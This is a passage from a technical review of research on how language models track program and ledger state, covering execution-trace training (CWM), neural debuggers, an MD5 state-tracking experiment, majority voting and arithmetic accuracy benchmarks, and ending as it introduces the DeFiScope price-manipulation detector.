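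Li and colleagues found no evidence that models go through a program line by line internally, even when they track its variables correctly. They trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the current state from the network's internal activity at each layer. They also replaced parts of that activity with activity from another input to see which parts the answer depended on.

In both experiments, the results were consistent with the network merging neighbouring lines. Deeper layers could solve exponentially longer sequences, as expected if each layer joins stretches that the previous one has already merged. Such a network mostly holds the combined effects of longer and longer stretches of the program, and has no list of successive states.

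Some of the models used a shortcut. They first computed the permutation's parity, which is whether it consists of an odd or an even number of two-item swaps. This is easy because it only takes counting, and it rules out half of the 120 possible orders. These models then worked out the rest by a method similar to merging. Beyond a certain length, they still got the parity right but the order wrong. The models without the shortcut were generally more accurate on longer sequences, but their accuracy also dropped steeply past a certain length. Even with the same architecture, changing the order of the training data could change which method a model learned.

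All of those models had special training on permutations. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined three general models that had no such training and ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters. The models read a description of seven boxes, followed by a series of steps in which objects are put in, taken out or moved, and then answer a question about what one box contains.

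In CodeLlama-13B, probes for the location of every mentioned object were right less than 30% of the time, where chance was about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. The model seems to gather the relevant statements in parallel once it reaches the question, rather than keeping a table of all the boxes as it reads. The probes detect only information stored in a simple linear form, so they could have missed a more complicated table, but the gap between the two results is large.

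The models handle removal in a particularly fragile way. Tang and colleagues found that the models attach a kind of tag to a removed object, which makes them less likely to name it, whichever box the question is about. The researchers used this to predict mistakes that existing tests had missed, then confirmed them. Cancelling the tag inside the network fixed part of the problem.

Gathering statements at the end would work fairly well for plain transfers, where a model could add up every payment that names Ana. It wouldn't work for a pool, because the list of trades doesn't include the payouts.

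### When the model writes down every state

Rahmani mainly studied CWM, a transformer trained on execution traces to write out each line of a program as it runs, together with the values of the variables. CWM's accuracy on the five-variable test collapsed on long programs, even though the depth limit shouldn't matter when the full state is always written out. The paper reports the collapse beyond 64 lines, and the blog post reports 0% accuracy from 64 lines onwards.

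Rahmani read the faulty traces and found that CWM usually updated the variables correctly. Its typical error was miscopying the next line of the program. In a three-variable example, the values start at 6, 6, 8, and CWM correctly applies `a, b, c = b, c, a` to get 6, 8, 6. The next line is `a, b, c = b, a, c`, but CWM writes `a, b, c = c, a, b`, which isn't in the program. It executes that line correctly and gets 6, 6, 8 instead of 8, 6, 6. Every later state is then likely to be wrong.

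Rahmani tested value prediction separately by using teacher forcing, which supplied the correct line at every step so that CWM only had to predict the values. Accuracy at 128 lines was then about 90%. This supports his conclusion that the invented lines are the main fault, though he doesn't report how many failures began with one.

The paper and the blog post describe the test differently, which affects how impressive the 90% is. According to the paper, the test supplies the correct operation. The blog post says it also supplies the correct state after each operation. If CWM had to continue from its own states, getting 90% of the final answers right would imply a step accuracy of about 99.92%, or one mistake in roughly 1,200 updates. If the test replaced every state with the correct one, CWM never had to carry a state for more than one line, and it got one late update in ten wrong even from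 a correct starting point. In that case, the test would also have corrected any faulty updates, so the improvement couldn't all be attributed to the correct operations.

Rahmani also ran GPT-5, a model from 2025, on the same programs. Its accuracy fell as the programs got longer, too. The blog post describes the decline as rapid but gives no percentages. The prompt told GPT-5 to trace the code carefully but reply with only the five final values, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The description of the setup doesn't specify how much reasoning GPT-5 could do before replying. With thinking, GPT-5 added up far longer lists in the test by Sinha and colleagues, so its decline within 128 lines may be due as much to the setup as to the difficulty of tracking permutations.

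A model replaying a ledger could invent a line for a payment that nobody made and still do the arithmetic correctly. If the transactions are already in a list, software can prevent this by giving them to the model one at a time. This is harder inside a contract, because the code branches. The sender's balance determines whether the transfer or the error message runs next, so software that always supplies the correct next line must already have the correct state.

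## Training a model on execution traces

CWM, which miscopied lines in the permutation test, stands for Code World Model. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team released it in September 2025 and described its training in *CWM* (2025). A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. Here the environment is a running Python program, the actions are its lines of code, and the model predicts the new values of the variables.

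CWM has 32 billion parameters. Meta first trained it on 8 trillion tokens of mostly ordinary text and code, then on 5 trillion more in mid-training, the stage between general training and fine-tuning. About 30% of the mid-training data showed what happens when code runs, in the form of execution traces and records of software agents working on real projects.

Most of the traces come from more than 120 million Python functions. The team generated inputs for these functions, partly with a language model and partly by fuzzing (trying many semi-random values), then ran them and recorded the local variables at every line. They also traced programming contest solutions and the test suites of software projects.

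This data leaves out two things that matter for tracking balances. The team discarded any run of a contest solution with more than 10,000 recorded line events, so the longest loops are missing. The function traces omit global variables, where a Python program could naturally keep balances between calls.

### One payment as a trace

Suppose a function makes a payment and charges a 1% fee:

```python
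def pay(balance, amount):
    fee = amount // 100
    if balance >= amount + fee:
        balance -= amount + fee
    return balance
```

In CWM's format, the call `pay(500, 200)` produces the following trace. The table uses words where the real format has special markers.

| Event | Variables before the line runs | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Call | balance 500, amount 200 | `def pay(balance, amount):` |
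| Line | balance .., amount .. | `fee = amount // 100` |
| Line | balance .., amount .., fee 2 | `if balance >= amount + fee:` |
| Line | balance .., amount .., fee .. | `balance -= amount + fee` |
| Line | balance 298, amount .., fee .. | `return balance` |
| Return | value returned: 298 | `return balance` |

Each snapshot shows the variables just before the line runs, so the effect of a line appears in the next row. Two dots mean that a value hasn't changed. They save tokens, but the model has to look back for the value. When it subtracts 202, the 500 it needs is at the top of the trace.

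The model receives the program and the call, and generates everything after that. To generate the correct line after the `if`, it has to determine whether the balance of 500 covers 202. If the balance were 201, the next line would be `return balance`, and the payment would not go through.

### Earlier scratchpads

The idea of training on traces goes back to Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021). In *Show Your Work*, they trained language models to write intermediate steps in what they called a scratchpad. For code, the scratchpad held each executed line followed by the local variables. They fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on 400 synthetic programs built from simple loops, conditions and the numbers 0, 1 and 2. On 200 new programs of the same kind, it got 41.5% right when it wrote the trace and 20% when it gave the output directly.

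Those scores are outdated, but another result from Nye and colleagues explains why Meta later collected so many traces. When they trained on only 374 human-written programming problems, the tracing model scored 5%, compared with 10% for the direct model. Adding programs written by the model itself greatly improved the tracing model's score.

By March 2025, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues had about 300,000 functions and 1.5 million runs to train on (*What I cannot execute, I do not understand*). They tested their models on CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions. In the output half, CruxEval-O, the model gets a function and an input and must predict the return value. In the input half, it gets the function and the output and must find an input that would produce that output.

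The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 49.3% on CruxEval-O when fine-tuned to give the output directly. It scored 78.7% when fine-tuned to write full snapshots, and 79.7% when the snapshots included only the changed variables. CWM's format follows the changed-variables design, but keeps the names of the unchanged variables.

They also tried a dynamic scratchpad, which keeps only the current state and replaces it at every step. Training raised Llama's accuracy at predicting the complete next state from 10.6% to 96.3%. A run took 8.3 steps on average, so the formula for independent errors predicts a task accuracy of 0.963^8.3, or about 73%, and the measured accuracy was 73.3%. The formula was less accurate when each step was a single bytecode instruction, one of the smaller operations that Python translates a line into. Step accuracy rose to 98.8%, but the average run took 38.8 steps,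 so the formula predicts 63%. The model scored 73.5%.

A dynamic scratchpad did slightly worse than a full history on these short functions, but its prompt doesn't get longer as the program runs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues report successes on runs of up to 14,000 steps, in tasks such as counting how many times the Collatz rule (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add one) must be applied to reach 1. Those loops are unusually long for this kind of research, but they involve far less state than a ledger.

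### What the traces changed

Meta tested the effect of execution traces by training several 8-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data. Adding the traces raised the score on CruxEval-O, which tests predicting a program's output, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The score for predicting inputs rose from 45.8% to 51.5%. The score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, barely changed, going from 18.6% to 18.4%.

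The full-size CWM can answer CruxEval-O in four ways. *CWM* compares them before and after the final stage of training, which used reinforcement learning on coding, mathematics and software engineering.

| How CWM answers | Before reinforcement learning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the output directly | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Jumps to the return value in the trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Writes the full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
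| Reasons in ordinary language | 83.3% | 94.3% |

Writing out every state raised accuracy by almost 30 points over predicting the final state directly in the same format. It was also the most accurate of the four methods before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of reasoning by 11 points but didn't improve the traces, which makes sense because it rewarded answers reached by reasoning. However, the reasoning averaged 1,164 tokens, compared with 497 for a trace.

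In a 2025 comparison of models of similar size with thinking mode off, CWM scored 83.4% on CruxEval-O, Qwen3-32B scored 72.5%, and Gemma-3-27B scored 60.0%. CWM's score here is far above its score for direct answers, so the models were probably allowed to write out some steps. Qwen3-32B beat CWM on most of the other tests in the comparison, so CWM's lead on CruxEval-O probably comes from training on traces rather than from general ability.

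The intermediate steps in CWM's traces were also mostly correct. On CruxEval, 96.9% of the variable snapshots and 96.5% of the lines matched the real run, so even in short programs, choosing the next line caused about as many errors as updating the variables.

### Jumping ahead and running backwards

Programmers usually inspect a running program with a debugger, a tool that pauses the program at a chosen point and shows the variables there, rather than watching every line run. In *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CWM to imitate a debugger. They inserted randomly chosen debugger commands into recorded runs and trained the model to write the program's state after each command. A command can move to the next line, enter a function or skip over it, jump to the function's return, or continue to a chosen line, known as a breakpoint.

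In the payment example, a model that jumps from the call to `return balance` must write 298 without first writing the fee. The fine-tuned model scored 77.9% on CruxEval-O when it jumped to the return, 20 points more than the original CWM. It scored 83.2% when it jumped to a breakpoint, probably because the prompt then contains the return line, so the model doesn't have to find it. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on debugger traces alone scored 57.7% with breakpoints.

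On short functions, a model can learn to skip the written steps and lose only a few points of accuracy. But Beck and colleagues also varied how much of a run the model had to skip, and accuracy fell as the skipped share grew. A jump is a form of direct answer, so the limits on what a network of fixed depth can compute apply to it. The models reliably predicted the line where execution stopped, but most of their errors were in the values of variables, which are what someone tracking a balance needs.

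The neural debugger can also run a program backwards, which ordinary debuggers can do only after they have recorded a forward run. For 66.5% of the CruxEval functions, it found an input that led to the right output. Any such input counted, because different inputs often give the same output. In the fee-free pool with 1,000 of each token, payments of 99 A and 100 A both pay out 90 B, so the payment can't be worked out from the payout alone. Running backwards is therefore better suited to generating test cases than to reconstructing what a trader paid.

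### Rewarding correct predictions

Later researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the prediction of program states directly. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues at Meta (2026) started with traces that another model had rewritten as explanations in ordinary language. They kept an explanation only if its final output was right, so one with a wrong intermediate value could pass. They then gave the model they were training contest programs with inputs and rewarded it when it predicted the exact output.

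They applied this to an early version of CWM and tested it on two sets of contest programs. It scored 30% and 38% after fine-tuning alone, and about 89% on both sets when reinforcement learning was added. Meta's released CWM scored 60% and 69%. The contest programs are harder than the functions in CruxEval, so this is a larger advance than the figures for short functions suggest.

The ability also helped the model write code, but only modestly. The model could write several solutions, simulate each on the example tests and submit the one it expected to pass the most tests. This raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 8 percentage points compared with submitting a single solution. When the model used its predictions to repair its own code, it solved 63.2% of the problems in one set, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to write solutions. With feedback from real execution it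 solved 65.3%, so running the program is still better when possible.

*CodeRL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write programs and, whenever one fails its tests, to predict the final value of every variable in it. The reward is the share of values the model gets right. For the payment function, a model with the correct amount and fee but the wrong balance would earn two thirds. With a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters, accuracy on output prediction reached 85.0%, compared with 66.0% for reinforcement learning that rewarded only working programs. The average score for writing code rose from 60.9% to 63.7%. The results got worse when the researchers asked only about inputs and outputs instead of every variable.

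The same method had nearly the opposite effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The score for writing code rose from 30.9% to 42.1%, while output prediction stayed at about 41%, its level before any of this training. Apparently, a model can get better at writing programs without getting better at following them. Meta's 8-billion-parameter models had shown a similar separation of skills when they learned to follow programs but did not improve at repairing them.

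Some other attempts to train on traces did not help. *Debugging code world models* cites work by David Zhang and colleagues in which training on traces of human-written functions could even reduce performance. It also cites two other studies from 2025 with mixed results.

### When the trace runs out of room

Rahmani also looked for patterns in the programs that CWM gets wrong. He had it trace the functions in CruxEval-O and HumanEval, a code-writing benchmark that he turned into 723 output predictions. Each answer was limited to about 8,000 tokens. On CruxEval-O, 14.2% of the answers were wrong and 0.8% were incomplete because the trace hit the limit. On HumanEval, 4.5% were wrong and 4.1% were incomplete, so the token limit caused nearly half of the failures even though the functions are short.

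A short function can produce a long trace if it contains a loop. Two nested loops over the same list take four times as many steps when the list doubles in length. Other traces grew too long because the program went through a long text character by character, or because it kept adding to a list while looping over it and never finished.

In CWM's traces for CruxEval, a line takes about 11 tokens and a snapshot about 12, so 8,000 tokens hold at most about 350 executed lines. A loop that executes three lines per payment would reach that limit after about 115 payments. CWM's full context of 131,000 tokens would hold about 16 times as many.

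A trace with a table of balances would use up the token budget much sooner. The two dots stand for a whole variable that hasn't changed, and a Python dictionary with 100 balances is a single variable. The snapshot after each transfer would have to repeat all 100 balances, including the 98 that stayed the same. At five tokens per account, that is 500 tokens per transfer, and the budget would run out after 16 transfers.

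One remedy is to record the program's state less often. The training data in *CodeAlchemy* (2026) contains 1.3 million programs and traces in 14 languages. Its programs print their state only at selected moments, such as when a sum has risen by more than 500 since the last checkpoint. This shortens the trace but leaves the model more to work out between entries. Siems and colleagues found that a transformer stopped learning the permutation task when the printed states became too sparse, so there is probably a limit to how much a trace can omit.

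### Why text is harder than lists

Text made up 73% of CWM's wrong answers in CruxEval-O but 46% of the correct outputs, and the pattern was similar in HumanEval. The programs with text might simply have been harder, so Rahmani built programs that all had the same structure. Each program applied a series of simple functions, each to the result of the previous one, with no loops or branches between them.

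CWM got every answer right when it had to apply five functions in a row to numbers, lists, sets, dictionaries and three other kinds of data. With text, its accuracy was 75% for two functions, 58% for three, 39% for four and 25% for five. The test included only text functions that CWM did well on alone, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If the errors were independent, CWM would get five in a row right 79% of the time. These functions are evidently harder for CWM when applied to the output of other functions.

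Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, which cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. Common combinations of characters become one token, and the cuts depend on the neighbouring characters. One of the failed programs splits the text `a-.-.b` wherever the separator `-.` occurs. The separator is a single token on its own, but the tokenizer cuts the longer text into `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, so the separator's token never appears. The correct result has an empty piece between *a* and *b*, but CWM put a hyphen there. Each text function can change the cuts again, which would explain why the errors grow so quickly.

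This explanation fits the examples, but he didn't test it by retraining the model with a different tokenizer. He did rewrite the failed programs, giving hidden intermediate values their own variables and turning some text operations into loops over single characters. This raised the score on CruxEval-O from 85.0% to 90.4%, but on five text functions in a row only from 25% to 28%. Since he rewrote only the failed programs, the scores could not have gone down.

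### How far this goes for balances

These results look encouraging for tracking balances, but the perfect scores rest on only ten programs for each kind of data. A model that is right 90% of the time would get ten out of ten in about a third of such tests. The number functions were also very easy: absolute value, change of sign, doubling, halving and the remainder after division by 10. None combined two variables, which even the simplest transfer requires.

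In the ordinary benchmark programs of CruxEval-O, CWM got whole numbers wrong about as often as other outputs. Whole numbers made up 12.1% of the outputs and 11.4% of the wrong answers, or about 13 errors in 97 programs. In HumanEval, it made about 6 errors in 228 programs with whole-number outputs. Some of these errors came from mishandling text. For example, one function counts characters by comparing their positions in a string, and CWM returned 11 instead of 10. Rahmani also lists cases where CWM lost count of how often a loop had run, which would cause errors in a ledger too.

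None of these tests uses numbers close to the length of a real 22-digit token balance. Maimon and colleagues name complex calculations, such as multiplying large numbers, as the main limitation of simulating programs, even after their reinforcement learning. One reason to expect this is that the trace format divides a program into lines but doesn't divide a line into smaller calculations. In a pool contract, the line `payout = y * d // (x + d)` contains an addition, a multiplication and a division, and the next snapshot has to show the finished result. With realistic balances, the model would have to write all twenty digits of the payout without first writing any intermediate steps.

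In a separate experiment, Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out each column and its carry. Large enough models learned to do this, and could also add some nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any they had seen in training. Models trained to write only the sum failed completely on the longer numbers.

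## Carrying exact numbers through 196 dependent steps

A model that arrives at a wrong balance may have miscalculated, or it may have calculated correctly with the wrong numbers. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) describe an experiment that can distinguish these two errors. They had gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI, compute an MD5 hash one operation at a time. MD5 turns a message of any length into a 128-bit fingerprint, and the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers through 196 tool calls to compute it. The first example also has four numbers to track, the balances of the pool and the trader, but the MD5 run is much longer.

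### One round of the computation

*The MD5 Message-Digest Algorithm* (Rivest, 1992) defines a state of four numbers, a, b, c and d, which start from fixed values. A short message fills one block of sixteen 32-bit numbers, and the block goes through 64 rounds.

A round first mixes b, c and d bit by bit. In the first sixteen rounds, it takes the bit from c wherever b has a 1 and from d wherever b has a 0; later rounds use other rules. The round then adds the mixed number to a, together with one number from the message and a constant. It rotates the bits of this sum to the left, so that bits falling off the left end come back on the right, and finally adds b. All results must stay below 2^32 (4,294,967,296), so the algorithm subtracts 2^32 from any sum that reaches this limit, as often as necessary.

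For an empty message, the first round goes like this:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Mix b, c and d | 2,562,383,102 |
| Add a (1,732,584,193), the message number (128) and the constant (3,614,090,360) | 7,909,057,783 |
| Subtract 2^32 once | 3,614,090,487 |
| Rotate left by 7 bits | 3,042,081,771 |
| Add b (4,023,233,417) and subtract 2^32 once | 2,770,347,892 |

The result becomes the new b. The old b moves to c, the old c to d and the old d to a, while the old a drops out. After the last round, four more additions combine the state with its starting values. Each round takes three tool calls, so these four additions bring the total to 196.

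If the model's sum before the rotation is off by 1, the rotation turns this into an error of 128. The next round then uses the wrong number twice, in the mixing and in the final addition, and further rotations spread the error to other digits. In a running total, by contrast, an error of 1 stays an error of 1, and an opposite error can cancel it later.

An MD5 run with exactly one mistake always ends in the wrong hash. The message and the state after a round determine the state before it, so two different states never lead to the same next state for the same message.

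### Separating carrying from calculating

In the first set-up, ordinary software does each calculation and returns the exact result. The software stores nothing between calls, so the model has to choose the next operation, supply the right numbers and keep track of where each result belongs.

In the second set-up, another copy of gpt-oss-120b replaces the software that did the exact arithmetic. Pai and Xian call the copy that runs the algorithm the driver and the copy that calculates the worker. The worker reasons before answering and does each calculation three times, and the driver receives the majority answer. The two copies computed a whole hash this way.

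Pai and Xian also wrote their own MD5 program and compared every call with the program's record. If the driver sends the wrong numbers, it has made a carrying error, even if the worker's answer is correct for those numbers. If the numbers are right but the answer is wrong, the worker has made a calculation error. Everything after the first error differs from the correct run, which could hide further mistakes, so they introduced the same error into the reference calculation to see whether it accounted for the rest of the faulty run. In each failed run, they traced the damage to that one error.

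The driver caused most of the failed runs. Its typical mistake was to put the four numbers in the wrong places after a round, for example by swapping c and d. It also skipped or repeated calls. Pai and Xian conclude that carrying the state was harder for the model than arithmetic.

The comparison favours arithmetic, though. In the first set-up, the software can't miscalculate, so the driver is bound to make nearly all the errors. Both kinds of error are possible only in the second set-up, where the worker has three attempts at each calculation and the driver has one at each decision. The experiment does show that exact arithmetic alone isn't enough, which matters for anyone who plans to give a model a calculator and let it keep the ledger itself.

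In seven long runs, the driver went straight from round 39 to round 48. The skipped rounds are the second half of a group of sixteen, and a couple of runs also skipped the second half of the previous group. Pai and Xian suggest that this error may be characteristic of the model. They add that no successful run contains the skip, but none could, since a run without those rounds can't produce the right hash. Skipping eight rounds leaves out 24 calls, so software could detect the error by counting 172 calls instead of 196.

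The worker typically erred by subtracting the wrong multiple of 2^32. The first sum in a round has four terms and can come close to four times 2^32, so the worker may have to subtract 2^32 anywhere from zero to three times. A wrong choice leaves a result that is negative or too large, and the worker often corrected such results before answering.

### What 21 out of 34 means

On the main provider, 21 of the 34 completed runs (62%) ended with the correct hash. Pai and Xian describe this as success on "a majority of completed runs". Another 71 sessions produced no hash.

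Some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers aborted, and those aren't evidence against the model. But a session can also end without a hash because the driver loops, which Pai and Xian list as a driver error. Leaving out such sessions makes the model look more reliable than it is. If all 71 counted as failures, the success rate would be 21 out of 105, or 20%. The rate for serious attempts lies between 20% and 62%, a range that is hard to narrow without knowing how many sessions the researchers aborted. The sample is also small. Even the 34 completed runs alone are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 76%.

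Both figures are still impressive for a task of this length. A model with 99% accuracy on each step would have only about a 14% chance of getting all 196 steps right. A success rate of 62% corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.75%, or one error in roughly 400 steps, and even 20% corresponds to about 99.2%.

These rates depend on the provider as well as the model. Pai and Xian found that the same weights took about 2.5 seconds per step through one provider and 13 through another, or roughly 8 and 42 minutes for a full run. Correctness had also varied between providers in the past, perhaps because some store the weights with less precision, so Pai and Xian kept the provider fixed within each experiment.

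### Repeating a calculation and taking a vote

Voting works well if the mistakes are independent. Suppose the worker gets a calculation wrong with probability e. A majority vote among three answers can be wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has probability 3e² − 2e³. If e is 1%, this is about 0.03%, and the chance of getting all 196 calculations right rises from 14% to 94%. The actual chance should be a little higher, because two wrong answers win the vote only if they match.

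Sinha and colleagues got only a small improvement from majority voting on the running total. One likely reason for the difference is that the worker's question is short and contains every number the worker needs. In a vote over a long conversation, all the attempts start from the same history, so nearly all of them may make the same mistake, which voting can't fix.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that completed a 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake by voting on every move. Each call to the model handles one move and receives only the information needed for it. The system keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and it discards replies with warning signs such as a wrong format, because these often contain other errors too.

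If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). At p = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong decision in a million, which would give only a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. If p is below one half, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

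In the puzzle, the vote covers both the move and the new position, and software passes the winning position to the next call. A miscopied position would therefore usually lose the vote. In the MD5 experiment, the vote covers only the worker's calculations, so it doesn't prevent the driver from recording a correct result in the wrong place.

### Keeping the reasoning between calls

The driver also depended on its earlier reasoning. When the provider's software removed that reasoning from the context between calls, runs failed within 12 to 24 steps. The calls and results presumably remained in the context, but the driver may have recorded the current round and the order of the four numbers only in its reasoning.

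The model's intended format may explain part of the collapse. According to OpenAI's developer guide *gpt-oss 中如何处理原始思维链*, software should keep the reasoning after a tool call until the model gives its final answer. A model that loses that reasoning partway through is working under conditions it wasn't designed for.

The effect is usually much smaller elsewhere. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), keeping earlier reasoning improved reasoning models' scores by about 2% to 5% on a multi-turn tool-use test. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) also reports consistent gains, the largest on long tasks such as research and software engineering.

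An agent's old reasoning may help because it stores the state, or it may matter less than the fresh reasoning before each action. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) separated these two effects in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their agent moves files that may be locked. Messages occasionally tell it that a file's lock has switched, but not whether the file is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history. They counted how many of the agent's attempts to move or delete files targeted locked ones.

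For Qwen3-8B in episodes of eight turns, this rate was 22.8% without reasoning and about 2% with fresh reasoning at every turn, whether or not the old reasoning stayed in the context. In episodes of sixteen turns, it was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% with fresh reasoning alone and 1.7% when the full old reasoning also stayed in the context. Keeping the old reasoning helped only in the longer episodes, which fits the MD5 result, although sixteen turns is far fewer than 196 calls.

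Outdated notes can also mislead an agent. Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 situations in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then announced a switch that locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 31 cases when it could see its earlier notes, compared with 10 when it couldn't. A note about a balance likewise becomes outdated when the next payment arrives.

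An agent can sometimes lose most of its reasoning without performing worse. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning*, removed up to 80% of the paragraphs in an agent's reasoning after each step, choosing those most predictable to another model. On 260 coding, office, security and web tasks, the average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718. These agents could write their conclusions into code and files. When a conclusion existed only in the reasoning, the agent later worked it out again, reasoned further or changed its plan in 67.3% of cases, compared with 36.2% once it was stored elsewhere. For a ledger, this suggests writing all balances to a file or a tool result after every transaction, so they survive if the provider deletes the reasoning.

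### Numbers longer than 32 bits

A 32-bit number has at most ten digits, while a balance of 1,000 tokens usually has 22. Every trade in a constant-product pool also requires division, which MD5 never uses. Longer numbers and harder operations could make arithmetic the main source of errors.

In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on numbers of up to 15 significant digits, including decimals. They told the models not to use tools. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for three of the models.

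| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% | 22 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | Maximal | 92.4% | 63.6% | 54.0% | 9,079 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | None | 74.6% | 20.2% | 16.4% | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Maximal | 89.4% | 87.2% | 45.4% | 3,133 |

GPT-5 succeeded only with written reasoning, which took 16,000 tokens per division. A hundred trades, at one division each, would take 1.6 million tokens. gpt-oss-120b could carry an MD5 state through 196 calls but got fewer than half of the divisions right.

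Language models make characteristic errors even in addition. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and give only the answer. Most models made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of error accounted for 63% of GPT-5's wrong answers, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

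One error is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one had been shifted a few places. The other is a wrong carry in a borderline column. In 347 + 152, the tens add up to 9, so there is nothing to carry, but a model that carries anyway starts its answer with 5 instead of 4. Carries travel from right to left while the model writes from left to right, so it has to predict them. For several models, these slips looked largely independent, and the chance of a correct sum fell with each borderline column much as the chance of a correct result falls with each step of a long run.

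Tokenization seems to contribute to digit misalignment. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, leaving one or two digits at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three. GPT-5 was more accurate when no digits were left over. A 22-digit balance leaves one digit over, so when a model subtracts a 21-digit payment from it, the groups in the two numbers don't line up.

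The newest models are much better. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, gave ten models 220 sums and products without tools. The prompt allowed reasoning, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The results for the three strongest models and gpt-oss-120b were:

| Problems | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of 10 and 30 digits | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
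| Sums of 100 digits | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Sums of 300 and 1,000 digits | 37 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Products of 2 to 10 digits | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Products of 15 digits | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Products of 20 digits | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The three strongest models made no mistakes on products of up to 20 digits or sums of up to 100 digits, which covers most token balances. The open model from the MD5 experiment usually ran out of tokens on the 20-digit products. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 failed on the very long sums, they gave complete answers that looked just like their correct ones.

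A perfect score on a test of this size doesn't establish that a model can keep a long ledger without error. Each of the three models got all 180 of the shorter problems right, but a model with an error rate of 1.6% would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. At that error rate, its chance of getting 196 calculations in a row right would be only about 4%. The models' actual error rates may well be far lower, but showing that would take thousands of problems. Mohsenvand didn't test these models on division, which sets the payout in a pool, so the 2025 figures remain the best available for that operation.

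### Changing how a model reads or writes numbers

Kreitner and colleagues propose a different way of representing numbers, called BitTokens. It turns each number into a single token that contains the 64 bits of a standard floating-point number: one for the sign, 11 for the size and 52 for the digits. It also adds the bits of the number's reciprocal, because dividing by a number is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal. Small models trained from scratch with this encoding learned to add, multiply and divide almost perfectly without writing out intermediate steps.

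But floating-point numbers of this kind hold only 15 to 17 significant digits. The realistic pool payout in the first example was 90,909,090,909,090,909,090 units. Neighbouring floating-point numbers of that size are 16,384 units apart, so the encoding can't represent the exact payout, however well the model calculates. Kreitner and colleagues have also tested the encoding only on small models, so its effect on a large one is unknown.

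Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, breaks long calculations into small steps so that the model doesn't have to carry them out internally. Software lays out the numbers on a grid, as in school arithmetic, and shows three cells at a time to a model with 0.8 billion parameters. For addition, the cells hold a column's two digits and the carry, and the model returns the digit to write and the next carry. The software writes these down and moves to the next column. For long division, the model estimates a digit of the quotient from the leading digits, and the subtraction that follows shows whether the estimate was too high.

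There are only 2,446 different views across all the operations, and the model gets every one right. Its arithmetic is therefore exact for numbers of any length, provided the surrounding software is correct. It solved all 220 problems in the comparison and all 50 divisions in a separate test with smaller numbers.

The guarantee holds only if the model receives just the current view. Mohsenvand proves that if a model can also read its earlier steps, no finite number of tests can establish that it will always be right. This applies to the MD5 driver, which needed its earlier reasoning to complete 196 calls. A Sketchpad-like worker's arithmetic could be guaranteed, but no comparable guarantee would prevent the driver from sending it the wrong numbers.

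## Inferring price changes from token balances

DeFiScope uses a language model to judge whether a price rose or fell. This task tolerates much more error than computing an MD5 hash, where a single wrong digit along the way makes the final hash wrong.

Zhong and colleagues' detector searches past blockchain transactions for price manipulation, in which someone temporarily moves a price that a contract depends on. For example, a lending contract may look up a token's price in a trading pool to set how much a customer can borrow against that token. If that price is too high, the contract lends too much.

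Older detectors such as DeFiRanger and DeFort compare exchange rates between tokens. This works for standard price rules like the constant product, but 42 of the 95 known attacks that Zhong and colleagues collected involved contracts with custom price rules. To follow those prices, a detector has to work out the rule from the contract's code, which DeFiScope does with a language model.

### What the model does and what software does

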